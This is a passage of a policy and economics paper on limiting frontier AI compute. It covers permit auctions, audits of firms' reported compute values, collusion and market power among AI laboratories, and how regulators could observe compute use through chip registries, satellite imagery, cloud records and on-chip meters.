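Montero's own auction works with a fixed total number of permits. Each firm bids by stating how many permits it would buy at every price. For each firm, the regulator subtracts the other firms' bids from the total supply to find how many permits are left at each price, then sells the firm permits up to the point where its bid meets this remaining supply. Afterward the firm gets part of its money back. In the example, A pays 35 and gets back 22.5, while B pays 15 and gets back 4.5. Their net payments of 12.5 and 10.5 are the same as under VCG, but the procedure looks much more like an ordinary permit auction.

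The refunds shrink as the number of firms grows, because each firm has less influence on the price. With one firm like A and nine like B sharing 50 units, A gets back about 14% of its payment and each of the others about 8%. In a large industry, Montero's auction is almost the same as selling permits at one price. The refunds are important in a small industry, and frontier AI is likely to be one.

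### Checking the reports

A regulator can also check whether a firm's report of what compute is worth to it is true. Inspectors would need to see research plans, unreleased results and sales forecasts, whereas the audits in earlier sections measured how much compute a firm had used. Economists call checking reports this way costly verification. Jaag traces the literature to Robert Townsend's 1979 work, which Kim Border and Joel Sobel extended to random audits in 1987.

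*Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) restates Border and Sobel's model. An agent holds a sum of money whose size only he knows and hands over part of it, claiming it is all he has. The principal can pay to discover the true sum. Because agents gain by claiming to be poor, the principal audits small payments at least as often as large ones and takes everything from an agent who has hidden money. An honest agent may receive a refund after an audit. The principal refunds unaudited agents only when the refund after an audit is already as high as possible, because unaudited liars would receive those refunds too.

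Which reports of compute's value a regulator should check depends on how it uses them. If a firm's fee rises with the value it reports, firms will understate that value, and the regulator should check low reports. If caps are free, firms will overstate it, and the regulator should check high reports.

Suppose the caps are free and either firm may be like A or like B. The regulator gives 7 units to a firm that reports a high value and 3 to one that reports a low value. If the reports are the same, each firm gets 5. If B falsely reports a high value, both reports will be high, and B will receive 5 units worth 27.5 to it, instead of 3 worth 19.5. A liar whom the regulator catches gets nothing. B therefore tells the truth if the probability a of a check is high enough:

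(1 − a) × 27.5 ≤ 19.5, or a ≥ 0.29

When only one firm reports a high value, checking that report with a probability of 0.13 is enough, because a liar would gain only the difference between 5 and 7 units. Low reports need no checks. The checks should be random because losing all compute is so severe a penalty that even a modest chance of it deters lying. Checking every high report would cost more than three times as much without making the firms more honest. The regulator must be able to enforce the penalty, however, and holding B to a cap of zero would require auditing its compute use with a probability of 0.40.

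Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png reached similar conclusions about taxes in 1989. They found that, in very general circumstances, a government should audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers found to have been honest.

*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a regulator that can check only a fixed number of firms and cannot charge them, as when carbon permits are allocated for free. In the best scheme, a firm can accept a basic allocation without being checked. If it asks for more, it enters a pool from which the regulator randomly picks firms to check, with larger requests more likely to be picked. The regulator gives firms that pass the check everything they asked for, gives those that it catches lying nothing, and gives those it does not check less than they requested.

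An honest firm therefore does better if it is checked. Brzustowski and Erlanson acknowledge that this may seem unfair, but it reduces the number of audits needed. In the example with two high reports, giving an unchecked firm 4.5 units instead of 5 makes lying less attractive, so the required probability of a check falls from 0.29 to 0.25. However, some compute then goes unused, even though both firms may have told the truth.

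### What honest reports do for audits of compute use

Once the regulator has honest reports, it can set caps of 7 and 3, which need no more audits than permits do. If an audit costs 10, the net value under VCG is therefore 74, the same as in a permit market, compared with 68 under equal caps. If the regulator instead checks high reports at random, at a cost of 10 per check, the net value is about 72.7.

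This assumes that firms would report the same values if they could also cheat on their caps. According to *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions* (Montero, 2005), the literature usually avoids this issue by treating firms' costs as private but their emissions as public. *Environmental Regulation with Optimal Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gottinger, 2000) is an exception, with private costs and a regulator that commits to monitoring compliance. Montero's auction paper leaves imperfect monitoring as an open question.

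Firms' reports become unreliable if they affect how often the regulator audits each firm. Suppose the regulator keeps equal caps of 5 and uses the reports only to target audits, auditing a firm like A with probability 0.35 and a firm like B with probability 0.15. A will claim to be like B, which lowers its expected fine to 3 per unit, so it uses 9 units and gains 8 after fines.

VCG payments do not prevent this. Suppose the regulator calculates the price at which reported demands add up to 10 units and divides it by the fine of 20 to get the audit probability. If A understates the value of each unit by 2, it receives a cap of 6 and pays 8 for it, and the audit probability falls from 0.25 to 0.20. A then uses 8 units, two more than its cap, and expects to pay 8 in fines. On average it ends up with 48, compared with 47 if it reports honestly and obeys its cap.

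A gains even more from a larger lie. If it reports that it has no use for more than 2 units, those 2 units and B's 8 exactly fill the limit, so the calculated price and the audit probability are both zero. A then pays nothing and uses 12 units, as it would without regulation. A permit market has the same weakness if the audit rate follows the price and one firm is large enough to move the price.

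The regulator can fix this by choosing audit rates without using the firms' own reports. If it is confident that the price will not exceed 7, it can audit each firm with a probability of 0.35, and A again does best to be honest. This takes 0.70 audits per period rather than 0.50, so the regulator loses the audit savings the reports were supposed to bring. It still benefits from giving compute to the firm that values it more.

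### Collusion

Truthful reporting is each firm's best choice when it acts alone, but firms may coordinate. Under VCG, A and B could agree that A will report having no use for more than 7 units and B will report having no use for more than 3. According to these reports, neither firm takes units the other wants, so both pay nothing. Neither firm gains by breaking the agreement, since an eighth unit would still cost A more than it is worth to A. The government loses 23 in revenue, but total use stays at 10 and each unit still goes to the firm that values it more, so a regulator whose aim is safety may not mind much.

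Collusion is more serious if the reports also determine the limit. According to Montero, Dasgupta and colleagues' tax would then give a cartel a reason to exaggerate what compute is worth to its members, and the regulator would allow too much compute. His auction avoids this because a cartel does best if one member bids honestly for the whole group and the others bid for no units. If the harm from one more unit is again half of total use, the firms would pay about 40.3 in total without collusion and 25 with it, but they would use 10 units either way.

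To collude, firms have to tell one another what compute is worth to them and compensate those that bid for no permits. Montero thinks tradable permits would make the compensation easy to arrange. AI companies might be more reluctant than other firms to share this information, since it could reveal their research plans to competitors.

### Values that change within a period

Firms can report only what they know at the time. If B makes a discovery after the caps are set and now values compute as highly as A does, another unit is worth 9 to B at its cap of 3. The regulator would then need an audit probability of 0.45 to keep B at its cap. With permits, 0.35 would be enough, as before, because B could buy units from A. If the regulator does not notice the change and keeps auditing at 0.25, total use rises to 14 under either caps or permits.

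The regulator could ask for new reports every few weeks, or it could allocate compute through VCG or Montero's auction and let firms trade afterward. In the example, the prospect of trading doesn't remove the incentive to report honestly. If A understated by 2 and later bought the missing unit from B at a price of 5, it would end up with 46.5 instead of the 47 it would get by reporting honestly.

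Firms also deliberately change what compute is worth to them by investing in better algorithms. Montero suggests holding the auction for a later period's permits before firms make these investments. Each firm would submit a separate bid for each amount it might invest. In theory, this leads firms to invest the right amount, but an AI company would have to predict what compute will be worth after research it has not yet done.

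### When the regulator cannot commit

Every scheme here relies on the regulator to keep its promises. As with audits of compute use, the regulator will be tempted to skip costly checks once it expects firms to be honest, a problem that *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) discusses. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because a policy of random checks is very hard to monitor and they can't tell how much effort goes into an audit.

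One solution is to delegate audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on totals that the public can observe. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government that does this for tax audits can do as well as if it could commit fully. It does worse if it keeps control and only promises to meet targets for the same totals. For compute, this is an argument for making the audit office independent of the agency that sets the caps.

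The regulator might also use a firm's report against it later. Suppose the regulator offers the menu of caps and fees with the highest possible fees, so that A keeps 12 whether it takes the larger cap or poses as B. By choosing the larger cap, A reveals what compute is worth to it. In the next period, the regulator could charge A the full 59.5 for 7 units. A would foresee this and pose as B from the start. A law that fixed the menu for several years would help, but would also prevent the regulator from responding to new dangers.

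Finally, A cannot verify that its VCG payment of 12.5 is correct without knowing what B reported, so a regulator that wanted more revenue could overstate B's loss. Montero suggests letting bidders see the remaining supply on which their payments are based. But with only two firms, A could work out B's entire bid from it. An independent auditor could check the calculation without showing either firm the other's report.

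## What a regulator can observe of compute use

So far, we have assumed that an audit reveals exactly how much compute a firm used. A real regulator would have to estimate this from evidence about only some of the factors that determine it. For example, a sales record shows that a firm bought chips, but not whether it used them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. It divides the work into three tasks: monitoring chips in known facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as limits become stricter, because a smaller facility is then enough to break the rules. The paper covers technical feasibility but not legal or commercial obstacles, and specialized AI chips but not consumer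 graphics cards.

### Chip sales and registries

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Seven of the eight proposals include one. A registry is feasible because few companies make the essential parts and machines. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chipmakers and buyers would bear most of the cost, because they would have to file a report whenever a chip changed hands. The government would pay for the database and for spot checks, which are cheap if the IAPS estimate in an earlier section is right.

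The closest thing to a test so far is the work of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that traces chips without a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites. About 1.1 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner are in China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the 4.5 million.

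A million chips is about 5% of the total. An aggregate limit might still work despite an error of that size, but a limit on single training runs would not, because a small fraction of those chips would be enough for a very large run.

Even a perfect chip registry would not show how the chips are used. A thousand H100s need about 23 days to perform 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilization but only 13 days at 90%, and their registry entry is the same in both cases.

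### Power, satellites and site inspections

Large data centers are easy to detect. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four that were below that level.

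Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, from above and in electricity records. There are also many more of them to check. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

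If the owner tries to conceal a facility, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would probably be difficult. Both figures are uncertain. The lower one rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Whistleblowers could also reveal facilities that satellites miss.

Even a hidden site at the bottom of this range, with 10,000 H100s, would be a problem for the strictest proposals. At 50% utilization, it could reach the MIRI draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for a training run in a little over two days. The draft also limits compute outside monitored facilities to 16 H100-equivalents, about 600 times less than the smallest site satellites can reliably find. Enforcing that limit would have to depend on chip tracking and informants.

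Hidden capacity also limits what audits can achieve. In the running example, where the permit price is 5 and the fine is 20, even auditing a firm every period would deter it from using hidden compute only if each audit had at least a 25% chance of finding it. With equal caps, the chance would have to be at least 35% for firm A.

Satellite monitoring needs no cooperation from the firm or its government, so the country that wants the information pays for it. Electricity records require help from utilities. They are the only remote source discussed here that indicates how heavily a site is being used, but they can't show what it is being used for. Site inspections reveal more, because inspectors can count chips and attach their own instruments to power and network cables. They are also more intrusive, because the firm has to let outsiders into buildings full of trade secrets.

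Remote monitoring has worked for finding large facilities and estimating their capacity. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company documents to confirm the details of each site. A regulator could use this evidence to decide where to send inspectors, but not to determine whether a firm has exceeded its cap.

### Cloud providers' records

AI developers often use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute each large developer uses separately from how much it owns, because some developers mainly rent from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of that compute. A regulator that monitored only the leading laboratories' own buildings would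 therefore miss the chips they rent and many others they could rent.

Cloud providers can fill much of this gap. They bill customers for chips and time, so they already have records of both. According to research by Heim and colleagues, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, providers can also see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. The cost to providers should be modest, although customers would lose some privacy.

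Cloud providers' records do not cover chips that a developer owns, and no provider sees everything a customer rents elsewhere. The records are also less independent when the cloud provider is itself a developer, as Google is. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require providers to verify their customers' identities.

The American export rule of November 2026 is the first large test of such records, but in early December it was too soon to know whether the rule worked.

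### Declared workloads

A developer knows what its chips are doing, and a regulator can require it to report this. A useful declaration would list each job, its purpose and the number of chip-hours it took. The regulator could then compare the total with other evidence. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the firm declares 6 million, and power records suggest that chips were idle for another 0.7 million, the firm has to account for the remaining 0.5 million. Those unexplained chip-hours are only 7% of the total, but with H100s at 50% utilization they are enough for almost 10^24 FLOP.

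Inspectors can verify a declared training run by rerunning part of it and checking that they get the same result. Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show what it trained without revealing its secrets. Both methods can expose a false description of a job, but neither reveals a job that the developer left out, so the regulator can check that declarations are complete only for the chips on its list.

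The developer pays for the record keeping. Reruns also use compute. If inspectors repeated 1% of all declared work, they would need about 1% as much compute as the firms had used. The regulator would have to decide whether this compute counts toward the limit.

No government required developers to declare all their compute in this way in 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, relies on internal controls and independent auditors. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that the accord doesn't set aside any compute for safety research. Anthropic began publishing some figures voluntarily that month. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment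 teams.

### Meters on the chip

The most direct way to measure compute use is to have the chip record how much work it does. Half of the eight proposals include some form of on-chip verification. Another design requires the chip to have a license that the regulator renews periodically. In principle, such a license could allow a fixed amount of work, so it would act as a permit that the chip enforces, and the regulator could rely less on fines.

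A meter would measure utilization, which registries and satellite images do not show. It would not show what the work was for, and it would cover only the chips that had a meter. Millions of chips are already in use, and many may lack the security features that a trustworthy meter needs. Inspectors could measure these chips from outside, through their power use and network traffic, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether this would work for every chip.

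Chip designers would have to develop the meters and protect them from tampering, and would probably pass much of the cost on to buyers, but the regulator would need fewer inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the technical details were still unfinished in 2026. The November 2026 export rule counts the capacity of rented chips, not the computation they perform.

### Why limits on research compute need labels

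Many proposals would restrict only part of a developer's compute. Calero's cap applies to research and development, and Dean and Larsen's to research that makes AI more capable. To enforce either cap, a regulator has to know what each job is for, even if it can measure every chip's use perfectly.

The best public example of such labeling is Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety. The figure covers the week from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). "Safety" here includes alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and evaluation. Safety's share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s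 work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic calls its figures conservative because, when compute served safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* adds that the estimate relies on "best-effort labels".

The way a laboratory counts mixed work can greatly change its reported safety share. Suppose it uses 6% of its research compute purely for safety and another 10% for work that serves both purposes equally. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share is 6%. If the laboratory split the mixed work evenly, the share would be 11%, and if it counted all of it as safety, 16%. With a legal minimum of 10%, the laboratory would break the law only under Anthropic's rule. Anthropic had no legal minimum to meet, but a company that did would have a reason to choose the definition that gives the highest share.

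Financial accounts do not fully show how a firm uses its compute. Anthropic's registration statement, a document that companies file before selling shares to the public, implies that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest combines research and model development with internal use and service to free users. Anthropic says it manages its compute as a single pool rather than by workload.

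*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes what a regulator would have to observe under six rules for slowing AI development. Most of the rules come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress.

| Rule | What it requires | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Minimum shares for customers and safety research, such as 70% and 25% | How firms classify their compute, and what safety research they publish |
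| Pause, with all compute for customers | No capability or safety research | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause, with more safety research | Compute moves from capability research to safety research | That capability research has stopped and that "safety" compute is really for safety |
| Older models for research | Capability research uses a model from, say, nine months earlier | Which model researchers use |
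| Safety floor | Compute moves from customers to safety research | How firms classify their compute, and what safety research they publish |
| Risk ceiling | The monthly risk of catastrophe stays below a set level | The risk itself, as judged by outside assessors |

A regulator cannot enforce any of these rules by counting chips or operations alone. A limit on total compute is easier to verify because it requires no labels, but it also restricts customer service and safety research, which the regulator may want to protect.

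The think tank IFP proposes a conditional form of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks. If that research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute from it to customer service or to research that makes automation safer. A regulator would then need even finer labels for compute use, because it would have to distinguish one kind of AI research from another.

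The risk ceiling avoids the labels, but it requires measuring something that nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if no safety research had taken place, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Even if all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The regulator can allow 30 months for the whole period. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from data.

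Even correct labels may mislead a regulator, since some safety research also makes models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a regulator that fixes each use's share of compute before it learns how safety research works. In the worst case the paper considers, the chance of catastrophe is 5.9 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known. Learning in advance whether safety research also advances capability would eliminate this difference, but learning whether the research is unproductive would not reduce it. The calculation assumes that the information is free and perfectly accurate.

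If a limit applied only to research, mislabeling a unit of research compute as customer service would benefit a firm as much as exceeding its cap or permits by one unit. The regulator would therefore also have to check labels, as often as it would otherwise check totals, and these checks are likely to be less accurate.

### When permits count chips instead of work

If a regulator can see chips but not how firms use them, it may have to base its limit on chips. Permits can then do worse than caps. Montero showed this for pollution in his 2005 paper on markets with imperfectly observed emissions. In his model, the regulator knows what equipment each firm has installed to reduce pollution, but not the firm's output, emissions or costs.

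Trading lets firms with high cleanup costs buy permits instead of installing cleaner equipment, which saves money. But a firm's emissions also depend on how much it produces. If the firms that buy permits also produce the most, the dirtier equipment is used the most, and total emissions rise. Fixed standards then lead to less pollution than trading, and this benefit can outweigh the savings from trade.

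Montero applied the model to a permit market for soot and dust in Santiago, Chile, which covered sources such as industrial boilers and ovens. Many were too small for continuous monitoring, so the authorities based each source's permits on the most it could emit if it ran without interruption. Montero found that trade had probably increased emissions moderately compared with fixed standards, but that the cost savings were larger than the harm. He also studied combinations of permits and standards, and found that permits alone were best in many cases and standards alone almost never were.

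The same problem can arise with compute. Suppose one permit now covers enough chips to perform one unit of compute if they run at full capacity. A runs its chips at 90% of capacity and B at 50%. With 5 permits each, A uses 4.5 units of compute and B uses 2.5, for a total of 7.0. If B sells two permits to A, A uses 6.3 units and B uses 1.5, so the total rises to 7.8. The number of chips has not changed. In general,

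change in real use = permits sold × (buyer's utilization − seller's utilization)

In this example, this is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. Trade lowers real use if the buyer runs its chips less than the seller does. If A, the buyer, had a utilization of 50% and B, the seller, 90%, the same sale would reduce the total from 7.0 to 6.2. This could happen if A served customers and kept spare chips for busy hours, while B trained models day and night.

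A market for chip permits tends to favor the firm that runs its chips harder, because that firm gets more work out of each permit. If the values in the running example apply to actual work, trade leaves A with about 8.8 permits and B with 1.2, instead of 7 and 3, and real use rises to 8.5 units. B would then value another unit of work at 7.4 and A at 4.1, so the market no longer gives compute to the firm that values it most.

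The regulator could issue fewer permits to bring real use back to 7.0. The next table compares the instruments at that level, excluding enforcement costs.

| Rule | A's real use | B's real use | Value to both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps of 5 on chips | 4.5 | 2.5 | 60.75 |
| Tradable permits for 7.8 units of chip capacity | 7.0 | 0 | 59.5 |
| Tradable permits for 7 units of metered work | 5.5 | 1.5 | 61.75 |

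Equal caps beat chip permits here by 1.25. This result depends on the large difference in utilization. If B ran its chips at 80% instead of 50%, equal caps of 5 would result in 8.5 units of real use, worth 67.9 to the firms. Under chip permits, the same amount of real use would be worth 70.8, so permits would be better again.

These figures depend on utilization staying fixed, but a limit on chips gives firms a reason to use each chip more fully. B might rent its idle chip time to A. If all 10 units of capacity ran at 90%, real use would be 9.0 units under either caps or permits, even if no permits were sold. Cloud records could reveal such rentals, but a regulator that counted only chips would miss them.

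A reliable meter would let the regulator base permits on the computing work done. Trade could then no longer change total use, and B would not lose permits just because it used its chips less. The regulator would also have to reduce the number of permits, because replacing 10 permits for chips with 10 permits for metered work could let real use rise from 7.0 to 10 units.

In this example, metered permits are worth only 1 more per period than equal caps on chips, so the regulator should keep the caps if meters cost more than that. It may also prefer to count chips, depending on the danger it wants to prevent. Ten units of chip capacity can never perform more than 10 units of work, so a cap on chips also limits how much work firms can do. A firm with idle chips could start a large training run at short notice, and a meter would show nothing unusual until the run had begun.

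## What changes when a few rival laboratories hold the permits

The permit results so far assume that every firm takes the price as given. A large buyer like firm A would have a reason to buy fewer permits, because each one it buys raises the price of the rest. AI laboratories are also rivals, so one might buy a permit mainly to keep it from another. Both motives affect who ends up with the compute and how often the regulator has to audit.

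### How concentrated the market would be

Epoch AI attributes 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute to OpenAI, which would make it large but not dominant in a permit market for all AI compute. If only the five leading laboratories needed permits, OpenAI's share would probably be at least 20% to 30%, because together they probably used less than half of the total. A regulator can reduce market power by covering more firms, but then it has more firms to audit.

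New rivals are unlikely to appear quickly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

Concentration does not always lead to manipulation. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) reports that four firms received 43% of the permits in the first phase of the American sulfur dioxide market. The two studies it reviews found no sign that large firms had distorted that market, although neither directly compared permit prices with the firms' costs.

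### A dominant firm and the permit price

The standard model, from *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1984), has one large firm that can influence the permit price and many small firms that take the price as given. In the running example, let A be the large firm and B all the small ones. If A holds q permits, B holds 10 − q, and another unit is worth 8 − (10 − q) to B. The permit price is therefore q − 2, so it rises by 1 with every permit A buys.

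Suppose A starts with a free permits. One more permit costs A its price, plus the increase in what A pays for the q − a permits it is already buying. A stops when this equals what another unit is worth to it:

12 − q = (q − 2) + (q − a), so q = (14 + a)/3

With 5 free permits, A buys only 1.33 more, instead of the 2 it would buy in a competitive market. This lowers the price from 5 to 4.33 and leaves A about 0.7 better off. But the total value of compute falls from 79 to 78.6, because B keeps some compute that A could have used better. If A starts with more permits than it would use in a competitive market, it sells too few, and the price is too high.

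| Free permits for A | A uses | B uses | Permit price | Value to both firms | Audit probability needed for A | Audit probability needed for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 78 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 6.33 | 3.67 | 4.33 | 78.6 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 79 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 78 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A has a reason to distort the price unless it receives exactly 7 free permits, in which case it doesn't trade. This is Hahn's main result. To use it, the regulator would have to know in advance how much compute A should end up with, and a permit market was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

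Even so, the losses in the table are small. A market in which A uses its power is worth 78.6 when each firm starts with 5 permits, compared with 75 for equal caps. It does worse than equal caps only if A starts with very few permits, and the total is 73.6 if A starts with none.

Several large firms are harder to model than one. Montero shows that the usual extension of Hahn's model gives implausible results when there are hardly any small firms. In his example, two large firms would gain from trading but barely trade because they fear moving the price, and total costs are twice what they would be if the two bargained. A market of five laboratories might work more like bargaining than like Hahn's model.

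### Whom to audit

A large buyer is more tempted to cheat than a small one. If A leaves one permit unbought and uses the compute anyway, it saves the price of that permit and also pays less for its other permits. Chavez and Stranlund (2003), in *Enforcing Transferable Permit Systems in the Presence of Market Power*, work out what this means for audits. If p is the permit price, φ the fine for each missing permit and s the amount by which the price rises with each permit the firm buys, the large firm obeys as long as

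p + s × (permits bought) ≤ πφ

For small firms, the condition is still p ≤ πφ, but the regulator should audit a large buyer more often than the other firms. It can audit a large seller less often, because a seller that kept fewer permits for its own use would have to sell more, which would push the price down.

The simple rule of setting the audit probability to the permit price divided by the fine fails here. With 5 free permits each, the price is 4.33, so the rule gives an audit probability of about 0.22 for both firms. A would then cheat by using 7.67 units with only 5.67 permits, and total use would rise to 12. By buying fewer permits, A would also lower the price to 3.67. If the regulator kept adjusting its audits to the falling price, the audit probability would drop to 0.15, A would buy no permits, and total use would reach 14.

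To audit A at the right rate, the regulator must know how strongly A's purchases move the price. That depends on what compute is worth to the other firms, which is private information. The problem is less serious in a larger market. If nine firms like B and one like A share 50 units and each starts with 5 permits, the regulator must audit A with a probability of about 0.19 and the others with a probability of 0.17.

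The free allocation also affects who cheats. Van Egteren and Weber (1996), in *Marketable Permits, Market Power, and Cheating*, found that a firm with market power cheats less if it receives a larger share of a fixed number of permits. The small firms then receive fewer and cheat more, so total cheating may rise or fall. The last two columns of the table show the same pattern.

Chavez and Stranlund conclude that Hahn's allocation is generally not the cheapest once audits cost money. It is the cheapest in the running example only because the total number of audits is 0.50 in every row. In the earlier variant, where an extra unit is worth 11 − 2q to B, auditing costs less in total if A uses less. If an audit costs 60, the regulator should give A 4.5 permits. A then buys 1.5 more, and the net value is 55, compared with 53.5 if A receives 7 permits and doesn't trade. Chavez and Stranlund admit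 that a regulator would need to know every firm's costs to choose this allocation. With that knowledge, it could also set the best caps directly and get the same 55.

### Buying permits to hold back a rival

In Hahn's model, the large firm cares only about what it pays or receives for permits. Montero credits Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, with first noticing that the firm may also want to raise its competitors' costs. If the firms sell to the same customers, one can do this by buying permits that its rivals could otherwise use.

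Suppose A gains 2 from each unit it denies B, for example because B's next model appears later and A keeps more customers. To separate this motive from Hahn's, suppose A takes the permit price as given. A permit is now worth 14 − q to A, so A holds 8 units instead of 7, and the price rises from 5 to 6. The value of using the compute falls from 79 to 78. This total excludes A's extra gain of 2 per unit because that gain comes at B's expense. If the gain were 6 per unit, A would buy all 10 permits.

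B is now more tempted to cheat, because it could sell its last permit for 6 and use the compute anyway. The audit probability that keeps B honest rises from 0.25 to 0.30. A probability of 0.20 is enough for A, because any permit A doesn't buy goes to B. A regulator that audited both firms equally would need 0.60 audits per period instead of 0.50.

The two kinds of market power can cancel out. If A starts with 5 permits, it tends to buy too few because it wants to keep the price low, and too many because it wants to hold B back. With a gain of 2 per unit, A buys 2 permits, and the result is the same as in a competitive market. But if A starts with 7 permits, the number recommended under Hahn's rule, it ends up with 7.67, and the price is 5.67.

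Montero doubts that economists can detect this behavior from trading data. A firm that dominates its product market also tends to produce less to keep its prices high, so it needs fewer permits. In his example, this and other effects completely offset the wish to hold back rivals, so the amount of permit trading does not change. He also discusses evidence that California electricity companies used high permit prices to justify higher bids for electricity, but a company did not need to be large in the permit market to do this.

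The motive may be stronger in AI than in the industries Montero studied, because laboratories compete to be first as well as to sell more.

### Position limits, auctions and expiring permits

A position limit restricts how many permits one firm may hold. In the example where A wants to hold B back, a limit of 7 would restore the competitive result. But the regulator has to choose the right limit. A limit of 6 would reduce the total value to 78, no better than letting A buy 8. If compute turned out to be worth 2 more to A than expected, A should have 8 units, but a limit of 7 would prevent that and raise the audit probability that A needs to 0.35. A position limit is in effect a cap on the largest firm, and setting it takes the same information as setting any firm's cap. The regulator would also have to count permits held by subsidiaries and close partners.

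Well-designed auctions prevent some manipulation. In an ordinary single-price auction, A can lower the price by bidding for less, as shown earlier. Montero points out that A could also skip the auction and buy from the other firms afterward, which gives the same result in the running example. His auction with refunds removes both incentives, even with few firms.

He illustrates the auction with a calculation for five sources of pollution on a Chilean river. A uniform standard would cost them $11.7 million a year. With the auction, they would spend $3.8 million on reducing pollution and $2.5 million on permits, and further refunds could return most of the permit payments.

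Even this auction would not stop A from buying permits to hold B back. If a permit is worth 14 − q to A, A will bid its true value and win 8 units. Auctions may also meet more resistance than free permits because firms have to pay. According to Chavez and Stranlund, nobody knew as of 2003 whether auctioned permits cost more or less to enforce than free ones.

A use-it-or-lose-it rule takes back permits that a firm leaves idle. Malik (2001), in *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating*, shows when a dominant firm would want to leave permits idle. Suppose it holds all 10 permits but can use only 3. It earns the most by selling 4 to B at a price of 4 and withholding the other 3, because selling them would lower the price enough to reduce its revenue. In Malik's model, this happens only if a firm receives more free permits than it can use. A laboratory might receive too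 many if its allocation reflected past training runs that it no longer needed.

With a use-it-or-lose-it rule, the 3 idle permits would go to B, and the price would fall to 1. But the firm holding them could avoid this by running pointless jobs, so the regulator would have to check whether the work was genuine. The rule also wouldn't help in the example where A holds B back, because A uses all 8 of its units. A regulator worried about safety may prefer idle permits, because they keep total compute below the limit.

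Regulators could also let firms save permits for later periods. Montero explains that this weakens a large buyer's power to push the price down, because small firms expect the price to rise and refuse to sell cheaply. In his numerical example, a large buyer can lower the initial price by only about 4%, and total costs rise by 7%. A large seller that starts with all the saved permits can raise the price by 55%, and total costs rise by 28%. Saving would therefore help only if the dominant laboratory were a buyer. Saving would also let a laboratory collect permits for one enormous training run.

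### When the prize for being first sets the price

The gain of 2 per unit in the example was an assumption. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a way to estimate how much of a laboratory's eagerness comes from the prospect of taking business from its rivals. In the model, each of three laboratories chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. A laboratory that does more of this research reaches a very advanced AI sooner and so has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them would have earned.

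Let N be the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ a measure of how much a head start improves the chance of winning. (Here π is not an audit probability.) Leaving aside the danger, one month saved raises a laboratory's expected payoff by

r + κπ(N − 1)/N

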